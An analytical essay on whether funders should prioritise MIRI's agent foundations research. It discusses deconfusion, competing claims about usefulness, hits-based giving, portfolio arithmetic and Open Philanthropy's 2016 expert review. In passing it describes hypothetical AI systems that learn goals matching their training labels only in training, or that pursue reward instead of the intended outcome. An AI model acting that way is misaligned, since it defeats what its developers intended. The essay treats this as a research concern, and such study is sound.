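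Anyone with the right training can check this and say what it changed, but its use for AI safety is much less clear. The advances at the top of the table are obviously relevant to AI safety, but it is unclear how much credit MIRI deserves for them. Soares argued that the idea of AI risk spread among machine-learning scientists only after its proponents had stopped talking nonsense. Some of those scientists may instead have changed their minds because AI systems were improving quickly.

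### What the history of science can show

Soares's new examples, like the ones he gave in 2015, are all successes, so they cannot show how often such research fails. Ben Pace, another commenter on Bensinger's post, asked whether anyone could say more about some further examples in the update, such as Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis (the theory behind calculus). He also asked whether this way of looking at history might itself rest on confusion about how such insights arise. No other commenter answered him.

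At least one attempt at deconfusion in physics failed. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, an invisible medium that physicists then believed filled all space. Different knots might explain the different elements, and his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait spent years classifying them. The theory replaced a vague idea of the atom with exact mathematics, and mathematicians still study knots. But atoms are not knotted vortices, and someone funding physics in the 1870s could easily have mistaken the theory for successful deconfusion.

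Faraday's case also differs from MIRI's in a way that matters to funders, because other people could check his work without understanding his intuitions. In 1831 he showed that moving a magnet through a coil of wire produces an electric current. Anyone who repeated the experiment had good evidence, decades before Maxwell's equations, that his ideas were promising. Cantor is a closer parallel because he had no experiments. But he was trying to understand infinity itself, whereas MIRI's mathematics also has to fit machines that do not yet exist.

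Pace gave a better precedent for questioning words that everyone else takes for granted. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who recalled that people at his school and university generally thought nobody needed to worry about what a word like "volume" really meant. Grothendieck worried about such things anyway, and said that three years of working alone gave him lasting confidence in his own ability. The story is a good answer to the assumption that experts would already have noticed if a basic concept were unclear. But it doesn't show how often such questioning succeeds, because Grothendieck is another example of someone who succeeded.

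### How anyone would know that deconfusion had failed

Becoming less confused may feel the same as merely becoming more confident. Shimi (2021), in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, describes this from his own work as a deconfusion researcher. An argument seems to clarify a great deal until a colleague finds a weak point, or people turn out to disagree about what the terms mean. The argument then becomes either trivially right or trivially wrong.

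Shimi warns that mathematics can hide the confusion it is meant to clear up. Researchers who are tired of muddy discussion may rush to a formal definition and explore its properties without properly checking whether it fits the idea they started with. The resulting theorems can be correct without making anyone less confused about the original question. He says he rushed into a definition himself when he worked on goal-directedness, roughly the extent to which a system pursues goals.

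In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth suggested a procedure that could visibly fail. He would define the concept for one use, then for others that are as different as possible, and then try to unify the definitions. He did not generally expect a good result from fewer than three uses. For "optimization", the uses might be describing a training algorithm, natural selection and a person carrying out a plan. If no single definition covered all three, the researchers would have to split the concept or keep working. The procedure tests whether they understand the concept, though it cannot show that AI designers need it.

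Soares claims that deconfusion passes between people, so another test is whether people who study the results start to reason better. By his own account, MIRI was not doing well on this in 2018. He repeatedly met people who had read some of its papers, tried to infer why it did the research, and come away with deep misunderstandings. He partly blamed the papers, and apologised that the ones he had written for academic publication poorly explained what he had been confused about. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell how much confusion the work cleared up. He also described most of MIRI's research at the time as a form of rambling, at best like Faraday's journal, and expected the understanding to become easier to convey later.

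That may be true of early research, but it gives donors no point at which to conclude that the work has failed. Soares set no date by which MIRI should have produced its equivalent of Maxwell's equations. Slow progress may mean that some earlier confusion is still in the way, and the ideas may need more time if outsiders do not understand them.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) offered a more demanding defence, based on a method from other alignment research. A Builder proposes a plan for safe AI and states its assumptions. A Breaker looks for a plausible case in which the assumptions are false, or in which they hold and the plan still fails. Demski argued that when researchers do this, words such as "optimization", "agent" and "values" keep coming up, and confusion about them blocks progress. The specific purpose of deconfusion is then to let the Builder state an argument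 clearly enough for the Breaker to attack it. If a definition of "agent" left the argument as vague as before, researchers would have reason to think the definition had not helped.

Demski gave the quantilizer, a design for an AI system that limits how hard it optimizes, as an example of the right way to work. Instead of taking the action with the highest score, it picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of the actions that some trusted source, such as a human, might take. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as great. Choosing from the top 0.01 percent would allow more optimization but raise the limit to 10,000 times. The guarantee is only as good as the trusted source, but it gives "too much optimization" an exact meaning that others can test and criticise.

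One reader replied that this method could lead researchers to keep assuming speculative dangers until they had lost touch with the real problem. In the reader's example, an AI system is rewarded for approaching diamonds. A Breaker would say that it might learn to pursue the reward instead, and researchers might then give up on ordinary training. The reader thought that researchers should first find out when that happens, and that experiments on existing systems could remove much of the uncertainty. Demski answered that the Builder was free to make such arguments. A funder could reasonably ask deconfusion researchers which of the dangers behind their work they could already test on existing systems, and whether anyone had tried.

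## Four different claims about how the research would help

Even people who followed MIRI's research closely disagreed about how it was supposed to make AI safer. For *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed papers and forum discussions and consulted people who had taken a position. They separated four claims that sound alike, which they call incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for the paper.

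### What each claim requires

The weakest claim, incidental utility, is only that HRAD research teaches people something useful for AI safety. Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory, argued that it helps researchers understand how an AI system could fail by making decisions in a flawed way. He did not compare this benefit with the benefits of other research. The claim is true if the research does more good than harm, but even that is uncertain. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because it might help people build powerful AI sooner.

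The other claims are much stronger. According to each, as Rice and Manheim state it, HRAD is the most important kind of AI safety research, and people cannot align AI smarter than themselves without it.

Soares, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI claimed that people must first become less confused about minds and agency. This deconfusion claim does not require an exact theory. Abram Demski, then a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2018 that he did not think there was a true decision theory "out there in the world", but that safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused. The claim holds only if clearer thinking helps engineers even when the theory stays rough, and if HRAD is the best way to get that clarity. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether HRAD was the best way, because machine learning research also reduces confusion and cognitive psychology might too. Others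 doubted that a rough theory would help.

Precise specification is the claim that researchers can find a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up and have its operators understand how it reasons. Demski expected people to be able to do this at some point, though he did not necessarily say he was working towards it. Paul Christiano doubted that researchers would find such a theory, because he expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Rice and Manheim read Daniel Dewey's doubts about AIXI as a different objection, that even an exact theory might not help with a practical system.

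The prediction claim is more ambitious still. Its supporters want a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including one that engineers produced by machine learning and do not understand. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made this claim, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. But John Wentworth, an independent-minded defender of such research, said he was working towards this goal. He thought the claim was true and enough to make HRAD the top priority, but that HRAD could deserve that priority even if the claim were false. The objections to precise specification apply here too, and the theory has to cover many more systems.

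### One agent or every agent

Rice and Manheim use a distinction from logic to separate the last two claims. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict how the advanced AI system x will act in a satisfying way". Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one system (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires a theory that makes it true of every system (∀x P(x)).

One reader of the paper doubted that predicting agents is just a harder version of building one. Writing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays, and someone might manage the summary without knowing the rules. But "for all" is a demanding requirement if it is meant literally. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Wentworth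 wants only rough predictions about agents, so the theorem does not refute him, but it does mean that his theory will have to limit which systems it covers or how much it predicts.

The distinction also affects who has to cooperate for the research to help. A theory that explains one safe design helps only if the people who build advanced AI adopt that design. If they use ordinary machine learning because it is cheaper or ready sooner, the theory may make no difference even if it is correct. A predictive theory could still help them, because they could apply it to whatever they built.

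### When the research deserves priority

Rice and Manheim summarise the case for HRAD as a Boolean expression, a statement made of simpler ones joined by "and", "or" and "not". In slightly plainer words, HRAD is promising as a priority if:

- AI safety matters (S), and
- safety research on machine learning is not promising (not M), and
- at least one of the following is true:
  - even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align advanced AI (I);
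  - researchers can find a precise theory (F), and people can use it to help align advanced AI (U);
  - researchers can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of arbitrary agents (A).

In symbols, this is S ∧ ¬M ∧ (I ∨ (F ∧ U) ∨ A), where the three alternatives joined by ∨ are deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. Rice and Manheim leave out incidental utility because it supports a different conclusion.

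The following example uses made-up numbers, which nobody in the dispute proposed, to show how much depends on the choice of claim. Suppose a donor gives S a probability of 0.8 and thinks that, if S is true, there is a 0.5 chance that machine-learning safety research is unpromising. The donor also assigns probabilities of 0.3 to I, 0.2 to F, 0.5 to U if F is true, and 0.05 to A. The middle column below shows the product of the probabilities along each route. The last column shows the product if the donor instead thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that machine-learning safety research is unpromising.

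| Claim the donor relies on | Probability of that claim | Case for priority holds, if ¬M is 0.5 | Case for priority holds, if ¬M is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconfusion | 0.3 | 12% | 2.4% |
| Precise specification | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 4% | 0.8% |
| Prediction | 0.05 | 2% | 0.4% |

A donor who accepts any of the three routes gets between 12 and 18 percent in the middle column, depending on how much the routes overlap. That figure falls to a sixth if the claim is about prediction instead of deconfusion, and to a fifth if the donor has more confidence in machine-learning safety. A donor can therefore decide not to prioritize HRAD without an opinion about its mathematics.

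The expression leaves out whether people could use a predictive theory, although Rice and Manheim acknowledge that such a theory might not be enough. It also leaves out whether the research would succeed in time. If the donor thought there was only a 1 in 4 chance of the research succeeding before someone builds advanced AI, the 12 percent would fall to 3 percent.

### The dispute over a precise theory of rationality

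Precise specification and prediction both need an exact theory, and it is unclear whether one exists. Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* credits Ngo with introducing the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. Its title includes "something like" because people also disagree about what is in dispute.

Ngo used the phrase for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. In Newton's physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is central to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and environment. Ngo was sceptical that intelligence would be like momentum, since it looked messy in people, animals and neural networks. He later described the disagreement as being about how much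 people can learn about the AI systems they worry about by studying the limit of perfect intelligence. By comparison, the idea of a perfectly fit organism may not make sense, even though fitness does.

Demski replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that the need for research hardly depended on this. Biologists have good reason to want a theory of evolution even though fitness is messy. He thought agent foundations researchers had inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from older decision theory and were trying to fit it to agents with limited computing power, rather than studying the ideal itself.

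Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that a rough theory could be useful but doubted that anyone could build much on it. People make complicated things in layers, which can pile up because each one is almost exactly reliable. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code or logic gates underneath. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to it. For example, the theory of evolution suggests that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria, and a biologist can explain why in a sentence.

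Rice and Manheim turn this into a definition, in which a precise theory can scale to two or more levels of abstraction or indirection and an imprecise one to at most one. Levels of indirection are the steps between a theory and the result people want from it. As Shah understood MIRI's plan, MIRI's theories would change how researchers do machine learning, and that work would then produce safe advanced AI. He expected the theories always to be too imprecise for the second of these two steps, though he said he held all of this with weak confidence. He had no such objection to clearing up the idea that people could "just unplug" a dangerous AI, because that idea is directly about AI safety.

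If the donor in the example accepted Shah's argument and cut the probability of I from 0.3 to 0.03, the estimate for the deconfusion route would fall from 12 percent to 1.2 percent. Precise specification would then be the best of the three routes, but Shah doubted that route too.

Daniel Filan, who expected a theory of rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, replied that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail because its designers allowed for failures. He argued that a theory could likewise support further layers if researchers knew how wrong it might be. Shah agreed that this would help, but said he would be surprised to see useful error limits for theories of embedded agents, since theorists did not have them for the main successes of deep learning.

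Demski answered that security experts look for an argument that needs only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Their confidence in a system does not usually come from predicting exactly what an attacker will do. Shah replied that the assumptions have to describe the system people actually build, and he expected an imprecise theory to fail at this. Shah's point seems to me the harder one for MIRI to answer, because a short argument about an idealised agent does not establish whether a trained neural network resembles that agent.

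By the end, Shah and Demski disagreed less than the word "realism" suggests. Shah agreed that people could learn more about ideal agents, and partly agreed that this would let them build AI systems they understood better. He did not think it would happen in time to affect real systems. Demski was also pessimistic about that, but he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without the theory, so he worked on the assumption that it would arrive. His case therefore depended heavily on other safety research being unpromising. MIRI later became more pessimistic about timing too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI's doubts about significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

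### Wentworth's search for definitions that hold up

Wentworth compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and pressure by the average behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from the laws that govern each particle, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. Similarly, engineers can read every number in a neural network without knowing what the network will do, and a theory of agents might let them predict its behaviour.

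Wentworth explained why such a theory might be necessary in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). Suppose people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI system to produce the good ones. They will sometimes label a bad outcome as good, and the system may also learn a goal that matches the labels only in training. Either error may be harmless until the system pursues its goal very effectively. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people or machines try hard to maximise it. In Wentworth's story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes produces tiny, useless ones, and when the planners switch to rewarding total weight, it produces huge, useless ones.

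Wentworth argues that some definitions escape this problem. His example is a secure device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers might make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signal, but an attacker could still learn something from it. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal is its square, the correlation is zero, yet a leaked 0 reveals that the internal signal was 0. Zero mutual information is a stricter condition that holds only when the two signals are statistically independent, so nobody can learn anything about one from the other.

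He calls a definition that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name", and wants one for concepts such as "optimizer" and "goal". Engineers could then inspect a trained system to see whether it contained an optimizer with the wrong goal. This is a version of the prediction claim, because the engineers could do this without having designed the system from a theory.

The example shows that exact definitions sometimes exist, but not that "goal" has one. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* suggested looking at a range of cases instead of judging by one. Zero mutual information also protects only the signal the designers thought to measure. An attacker could still use the device's power consumption, much as Bird and Layzell's oscillator used a stray radio signal. Wentworth grants that people sometimes find a safe method before they have the theory. The one-time pad, a code that uses a random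 key only once, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But he adds that people also got encryption badly wrong many times, and that with AI they might not find out until too late.

### Altair's restatement and the demand for experiments

The argument continued in 2025, when Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* described the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Researchers want to understand something real, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical. Altair runs Dovetail, a group that, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, uses foundational mathematics to study the nature of AI agents. He could not think of an experiment that would help with his current work, because he thought researchers already had enough information about agents and only needed to understand it. Like Soares, he used the theory of computation as a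 precedent.

Altair made more than one of the four claims. In the post, he hoped to prove theorems that would help people build safe optimizers, which is close to the precise specification claim. When a commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and complained that it made no testable predictions, Altair replied that he was trying to produce a theory that could make such predictions about current and near-future systems. This reply is closer to the prediction claim. He also said that after more than three years he did not yet have a theory to test, and might need a few more years.

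Another commenter objected that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use. The commenter added that a theory of agency should explain something about humans and existing AI models, since both are at least somewhat like agents. This is a strong objection to the prediction claim, which is supposed to cover every agent. It matters less for the precise specification claim, because a theory of one new design need not explain ChatGPT or a person.

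Cole Wyeth offered a small test of the kind the critics wanted, a prediction about real systems that could have failed. He had predicted that large language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from the universal distribution, the weighting of simple programs that AIXI uses. He reported that they apparently were. He called the connection very loose, and the result does not show how to make a model safe.

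Ngo also commented on Altair's post that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held a view very close to the realism he had criticised. The wider dispute remains open. In June 2026, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* complained that none of the field's progress made its goal feel closer, but also that nobody had a principled argument that the goal was impossible.

### Why being useful is not enough for priority

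A funder with a limited budget has to choose between projects, and incidental utility does not help with that choice. Suppose $100,000 spent on theory would reduce the risk from AI by one unit, and the same amount spent on testing existing models would reduce it by three. Both projects are useful, but the funder should pay for the testing first. If the numbers were reversed, the funder should pay for the theory first, even though theory is useful in both cases.

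A funder might still support theory on this basis if testing already had all the money it could use, or if no one else would pay for the theory. Rice and Manheim also note wide agreement that a portfolio of approaches is valuable. These reasons support giving theory some money, but not the view that AI safety is hopeless without it.

Funders have reason to ask applicants which claim they are making, because each calls for different evidence. For deconfusion, applicants could show that people who learn the ideas reason better about AI safety. For precise specification, they need a design and some reason to think AI developers would use it. For prediction, they could forecast how existing systems will behave and let others check the forecasts. If an applicant cannot answer Shah's objection but says the work is useful anyway, the funder may still have a reason to fund it, but no longer has a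 reason to put it ahead of everything else.

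## Hits-based giving as a reason to fund what cannot be evaluated

A funder who expects agent foundations research to fail may still have a reason to pay for it if success would be valuable enough. In April 2016, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was willing to make grants on this basis, an approach he called hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI later that year.

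### Why a funder might accept a 90 percent chance of failure

Hits-based giving depends on expected value, which is the average result a funder would get from making the same bet many times. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the second grant is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, so he considered the two equally promising.

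This shows only that a risky grant can be as good as a safe one. Karnofsky also suspected that much of the best philanthropy would be risky, and he gave three historical examples. In one, the Rockefeller Foundation began paying scientists in the 1940s to breed better crops for poor countries. Their work led to the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that may have saved over a billion people from starvation.

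His second example was the contraceptive pill. *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) recounts that the activist Margaret Sanger had the idea and the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus had a research team, but they could not proceed without a $40,000 cheque from Katharine McCormick. The third was the conservative legal movement in the United States, whose donors paid for long-term projects without anyone being able to predict their success. According to Steven Teles's history of the movement, these donors profoundly changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky chose all three examples for the size of their effects, whether or not they were good.

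He also thought philanthropists were unusually well placed to take such risks. They have less money than governments, but they don't have to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide audience, so they can support an unproven idea for decades. Venture capitalists similarly rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures.

### The rules Karnofsky dropped and the rules he kept

Karnofsky judged each rule of grantmaking by whether it would discourage the biggest successes he could imagine. He dropped the requirement for strong evidence because gathering it usually takes a lot of time and money, so an idea with strong evidence has probably had other funders. He also dropped the requirement for a high probability of success, because he did not think a funder could justifiably expect one without such evidence. He wanted to know what experts thought but would not defer to them, though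 he would take it as a bad sign if nobody with experience of an issue agreed with him.

He also gave up on fully justifying every grant in writing, because he feared that his staff would avoid a good grant if the case for it was too complex to explain to the public. Staff made their case internally, and other people wrote the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas.

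More controversially, he would not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. He was friends with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and lived with some of them. He thought that if he refused their advice, he might miss some of the few projects that mattered most.

The rules Karnofsky kept are mostly ways of choosing between risky projects. A cause should be important, neglected and tractable, meaning that people could make progress on it. The funder should ask how much good a project would do if it achieved all its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. The funder's staff, or someone they have good reason to trust, should understand the subject deeply. He also preferred to give strong leaders money with few conditions, and to keep the number of decision-makers small, because a compromise between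 many people is more likely to be defensible than exceptional.

### How the rules apply to agent foundations

Karnofsky's essay does not discuss MIRI, but Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning to explain its second grant to MIRI in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Although still sceptical of MIRI's research, it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The table below separates the connections that Open Philanthropy made when explaining its grants from those that one can only infer.

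| Karnofsky's rule | How it applies to agent foundations | Basis for the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Accept low odds of success | The research might be extremely valuable even if it looks unpromising | Open Philanthropy's 2017 explanation |
| Do not simply defer to experts | Unfavourable reviews may be wrong, because few people are clearly qualified to judge the work | Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation |
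| Look for neglected work | Traditional funders are unlikely to pay for it | Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation |
| Do without strong evidence | There is no benchmark, and practical use may be many years away | Inference |
| Do not expect to justify everything in writing | MIRI's researchers rely on mathematical intuitions that they find hard to convey | Inference |
| Consider the best and worst cases | The theory might make safe AI possible, or help people build unsafe AI sooner | Inference |

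Funding MIRI does not fit Karnofsky's picture of the ideal grant, in which a trusted staff member who knows the subject deeply is very excited about someone's unusual approach. Dewey had studied MIRI's agenda closely and still doubted that HRAD would help. Open Philanthropy instead relied on the possibility that its own assessment was wrong. That is a weaker reason to choose a particular project, because a funder could also be wrong about any project it turns down.

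### A formula and an example

Quality, relevance and replaceability can each have their own factor in the expected value of a research grant:

Expected value = V × s × r × (1 − c)

- V is the good that the theory would do if it worked and nobody else would have produced it.
- s is the probability of success, meaning that the researchers find the theory they are looking for. It depends largely on the quality of their work.
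- r is the probability that the theory, once found, would help people design safe advanced AI. This is its relevance.
- c is the probability that someone else would have produced the theory in time anyway. This is its replaceability.

A funder who thinks the research might also do harm would have to subtract the expected harm.

Suppose that a $1 million grant pays for a theory that would prevent 250,000 premature deaths if everything went well. The researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding it, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone else would have done so. These numbers are invented. The result then depends on r:

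| Chance that the theory would help designers (r) | Expected deaths prevented | Compared with a grant that certainly prevents 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 20 times as good |
| 5% | 1,000 | Twice as good |
| 0.5% | 100 | One fifth as good |

The two grants are equally good when r is 2.5 percent, so the funder only needs a reason to think r is above or below that. But no one has a reliable way to tell a 5 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance here. A referee who checks the proofs learns something about s but almost nothing about r. Dewey put r at about 10 percent for HRAD. As he understood Soares and Yudkowsky, they thought a catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on HRAD, though they left some chance that another approach would make that progress unnecessary.

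V is just as uncertain. Preventing 250,000 deaths equals reducing the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by 1 in 32,000. A funder who thought the theory would reduce it by 1 in 3,200 would have to multiply every expected value in the table by ten. The formula shows which factor two people disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement.

### The portfolio argument

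A funder can avoid some of this difficulty by asking what a project would add to the research already under way. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made this case in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). Nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, so she wanted different teams to work from different assumptions. Some of their research would turn out useless, but it would be more likely that at least one team was right.

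One assumption Krakovna discussed concerns how closely future AI will resemble current systems. If the resemblance is close, researchers can learn a lot by testing the systems they have; otherwise, they have more reason to work out safety from first principles. She thought safety researchers in industry tended to expect more similarity than MIRI did. Another assumption concerns whether an advanced system will be a single agent, as in MIRI's work, or a collection of separately trained parts that can check each other. She described MIRI's research as somewhat controversial, but thought it was quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

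A project with a low chance of success can add more to a portfolio than one with a higher chance. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that future AI will resemble current systems, and a funder supports ten projects that can succeed only if it does. In that case, each project has an independent 20 percent chance of success, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 62.5 percent. An eleventh project of the same kind would add only 1.5 percentage points, because it would usually fail or repeat another project's success.

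Suppose the funder could instead support a theoretical project that has a 10 percent chance of success if future AI is different, and none if it is similar. That project would add 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points. Its overall chance of success is 3 percent, compared with 14 percent for the eleventh conventional project, but it adds twice as much.

This seems to me the best version of the hits-based case for agent foundations, because it gives a reason to choose unusual research over other research that might also fail. But it still depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the theoretical project had a 1 percent chance of success when future AI is different, it would add only 0.3 points, and the funder should choose the conventional project. Krakovna wanted to cover the space of *reasonable* assumptions, and someone has to decide which those are. Researchers may have left an assumption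 unexplored because it is implausible. She also mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality filter. Funders would then not have to rank the good proposals, but they would still have to recognise them.

Open Philanthropy made a version of the portfolio argument itself. It gave intellectual diversity as one reason for its 2016 grant, and in 2017 it considered how different MIRI's work was from other AI safety research. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it still spreads its bets on AI and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. But its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after it decided that more capable AI had made experimental research more tractable. So a funder can accept the portfolio argument and still put most of its new money into work it finds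 easier to assess.

### Telling a promising long shot from a hopeless one

If a low chance of success is acceptable, almost any project can qualify. A perpetual motion machine would be enormously valuable, and its inventor could point out that most hits looked unlikely at first. Taken this far, the argument becomes the Pascal's mugging that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012. To avoid this, a funder needs a way to rank unlikely projects. Peter Hurford warned in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* that with poor selection the approach could turn into "random giving". He expected random grants to do about as well as the average project, which might be worse than a proven charity that helps the global poor.

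A funder can't easily learn from its failures whether it is selecting well. If each of a funder's grants has a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 59 percent chance that five independent grants will all fail. For a funder whose grants each have a 1 percent chance, the figure is 95 percent. Both funders would probably see only failures, although the first is choosing projects ten times as likely to succeed. At a 10 percent success rate, a funder would need 29 grants to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Open Philanthropy's 2016 and 2017 grants to MIRI were not independent tests, because they supported the same organisation. The calculation also assumes that people can recognise a success when it happens.

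Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has accepted part of this problem. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the potential benefits of hits-based grants, especially those meant to reduce global catastrophic risks, could more than make up for the lack of learning and adjustment. That is true if the benefits are as large as the funder thinks, but without learning, the funder has little chance of finding out if its estimates are too high.

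A funder's estimates will probably be too high for the projects it chooses, even if they are accurate on average. This is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a funder considers 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are real hits worth 10 units each and 990 are ordinary projects worth 1 unit each. In each group, the funder's estimate is correct for 80 percent of the proposals, ten times too high for 10 percent, and ten times too low for 10 percent. If it funds everything it values at 10 units or more, it will choose 9 of the real hits and 99 ordinary projects. It will expect 1,170 units of value and get 189.

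The funder's grants are still worth more than a random selection would be, at 1.75 units on average instead of 1.09. But the funder has overestimated its results about sixfold, and only 1 in 12 of its choices is a real hit. The problem is worse for research that is hard to evaluate, because large errors are more common.

Karnofsky had seen a related danger. He warned that funders who support exciting projects without understanding them may favour the ones that others have rejected for good reasons. His safeguards were meant to reduce such mistakes:

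- Staff should find out why other funders have stayed away, and look for the best arguments against a grant.
- They should tell decision-makers about relevant personal connections, ask how these might distort their judgement, and consult colleagues who do not share them.
- Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, who had to approve each grant, would question staff about gaps in the case and ways the project could fail.
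- The funder should admit its doubts, and publish the main pros and cons, its key premises and ways for readers to investigate further.

These safeguards are a good answer to the charge that hits-based giving means funding whatever sounds exciting. They also address the optimizer's curse if they make the estimates more accurate. If only 1 percent of the estimates in the example were ten times too high and 1 percent ten times too low, about half of the chosen projects would be real hits. It is less clear that study can improve estimates this much for agent foundations, since Open Philanthropy was still not confident that it understood MIRI's research after investigating it. Outsiders also have less opportunity to check for bias than before, because Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it works with since August 2017.

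Another remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the average result of similar projects. A funder who knew that only 1 in 100 such projects had been a hit would be suspicious if 1 in 10 of its proposals looked like hits. But the adjustment requires a record of how often similar projects have succeeded.

### How many hits has this kind of giving produced?

Nobody seems to have a reliable count. Hurford offered $1,500 for a study to produce one. One suggestion was to find the greatest successes of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and compare their benefits with the foundations' total spending. In March 2017 a volunteer took on a revised version for $2,000. It would have compared 40 grants from hits-based and evidence-based funders, using judges who didn't know which funder had made each grant. By August, Hurford had concluded that the project was not feasible because most foundations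 had no public digital records of their grants, and the existing records typically began after 2000.

Karnofsky admitted that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging by successes because the failures are forgotten. He argued that he had not picked them from a huge number of possibilities, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. Even if the pool of donors was small, the success rate also depends on how many other risky projects those donors funded, and he did not give that number.

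Coefficient Giving has since read and commissioned many case studies of philanthropy, and still uses the Green Revolution and the pill to explain its approach. Its 2025 letter also lists five of its own biggest wins. One is helping to start the field of AI safety, beginning in 2015. Another is saving more than 100,000 lives through grants to evidence-backed health programmes, the cautious kind of giving that Karnofsky contrasted with hits. The list doesn't include a count of failed grants, so it can't show how often a long shot succeeds.

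According to Davis (2018), Open Philanthropy assumed when it started making grants that it would publish an in-depth review of how each one performed. It later developed a different framework, partly because it thought its hits-based approach substantially limited the benefits of holding grantees accountable. Outsiders would still need to know about the failures to judge whether the funder is good at choosing long shots, even if it makes sense not to blame grantees when long shots fail.

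## The 2016 review: asking experts to judge the papers

Even a funder who accepts long odds needs a way to tell promising projects from hopeless ones, so Open Philanthropy asked experts to judge MIRI's papers before making its first grant to MIRI. The process is unusually well documented because Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews, and MIRI published its replies and the forecasts it had made before the reviews began.

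### How Open Philanthropy set up the review

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it leaned towards the work of newer staff. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much another new researcher might contribute, and to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its reviewers.

Christiano was one of four technical advisers who took part, with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. They divided the work as follows:

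- Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) was about getting a proof-checking system to reason about its own proofs. One outside expert and two advisers reviewed it.
- Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished paper on logical uncertainty. Two outside experts and two advisers reviewed it.
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, was about giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical connections between them. Two outside experts and two advisers reviewed it.
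- Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied how to predict the results of computations that are too expensive to run by observing smaller ones. Two outside experts and two advisers reviewed it.
- The fifth result was logical induction. No outside expert reviewed it, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential at the time. MIRI presented it to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review.

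This adds up to seven outside reviews, one fewer than the number of outside reviewers, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference.

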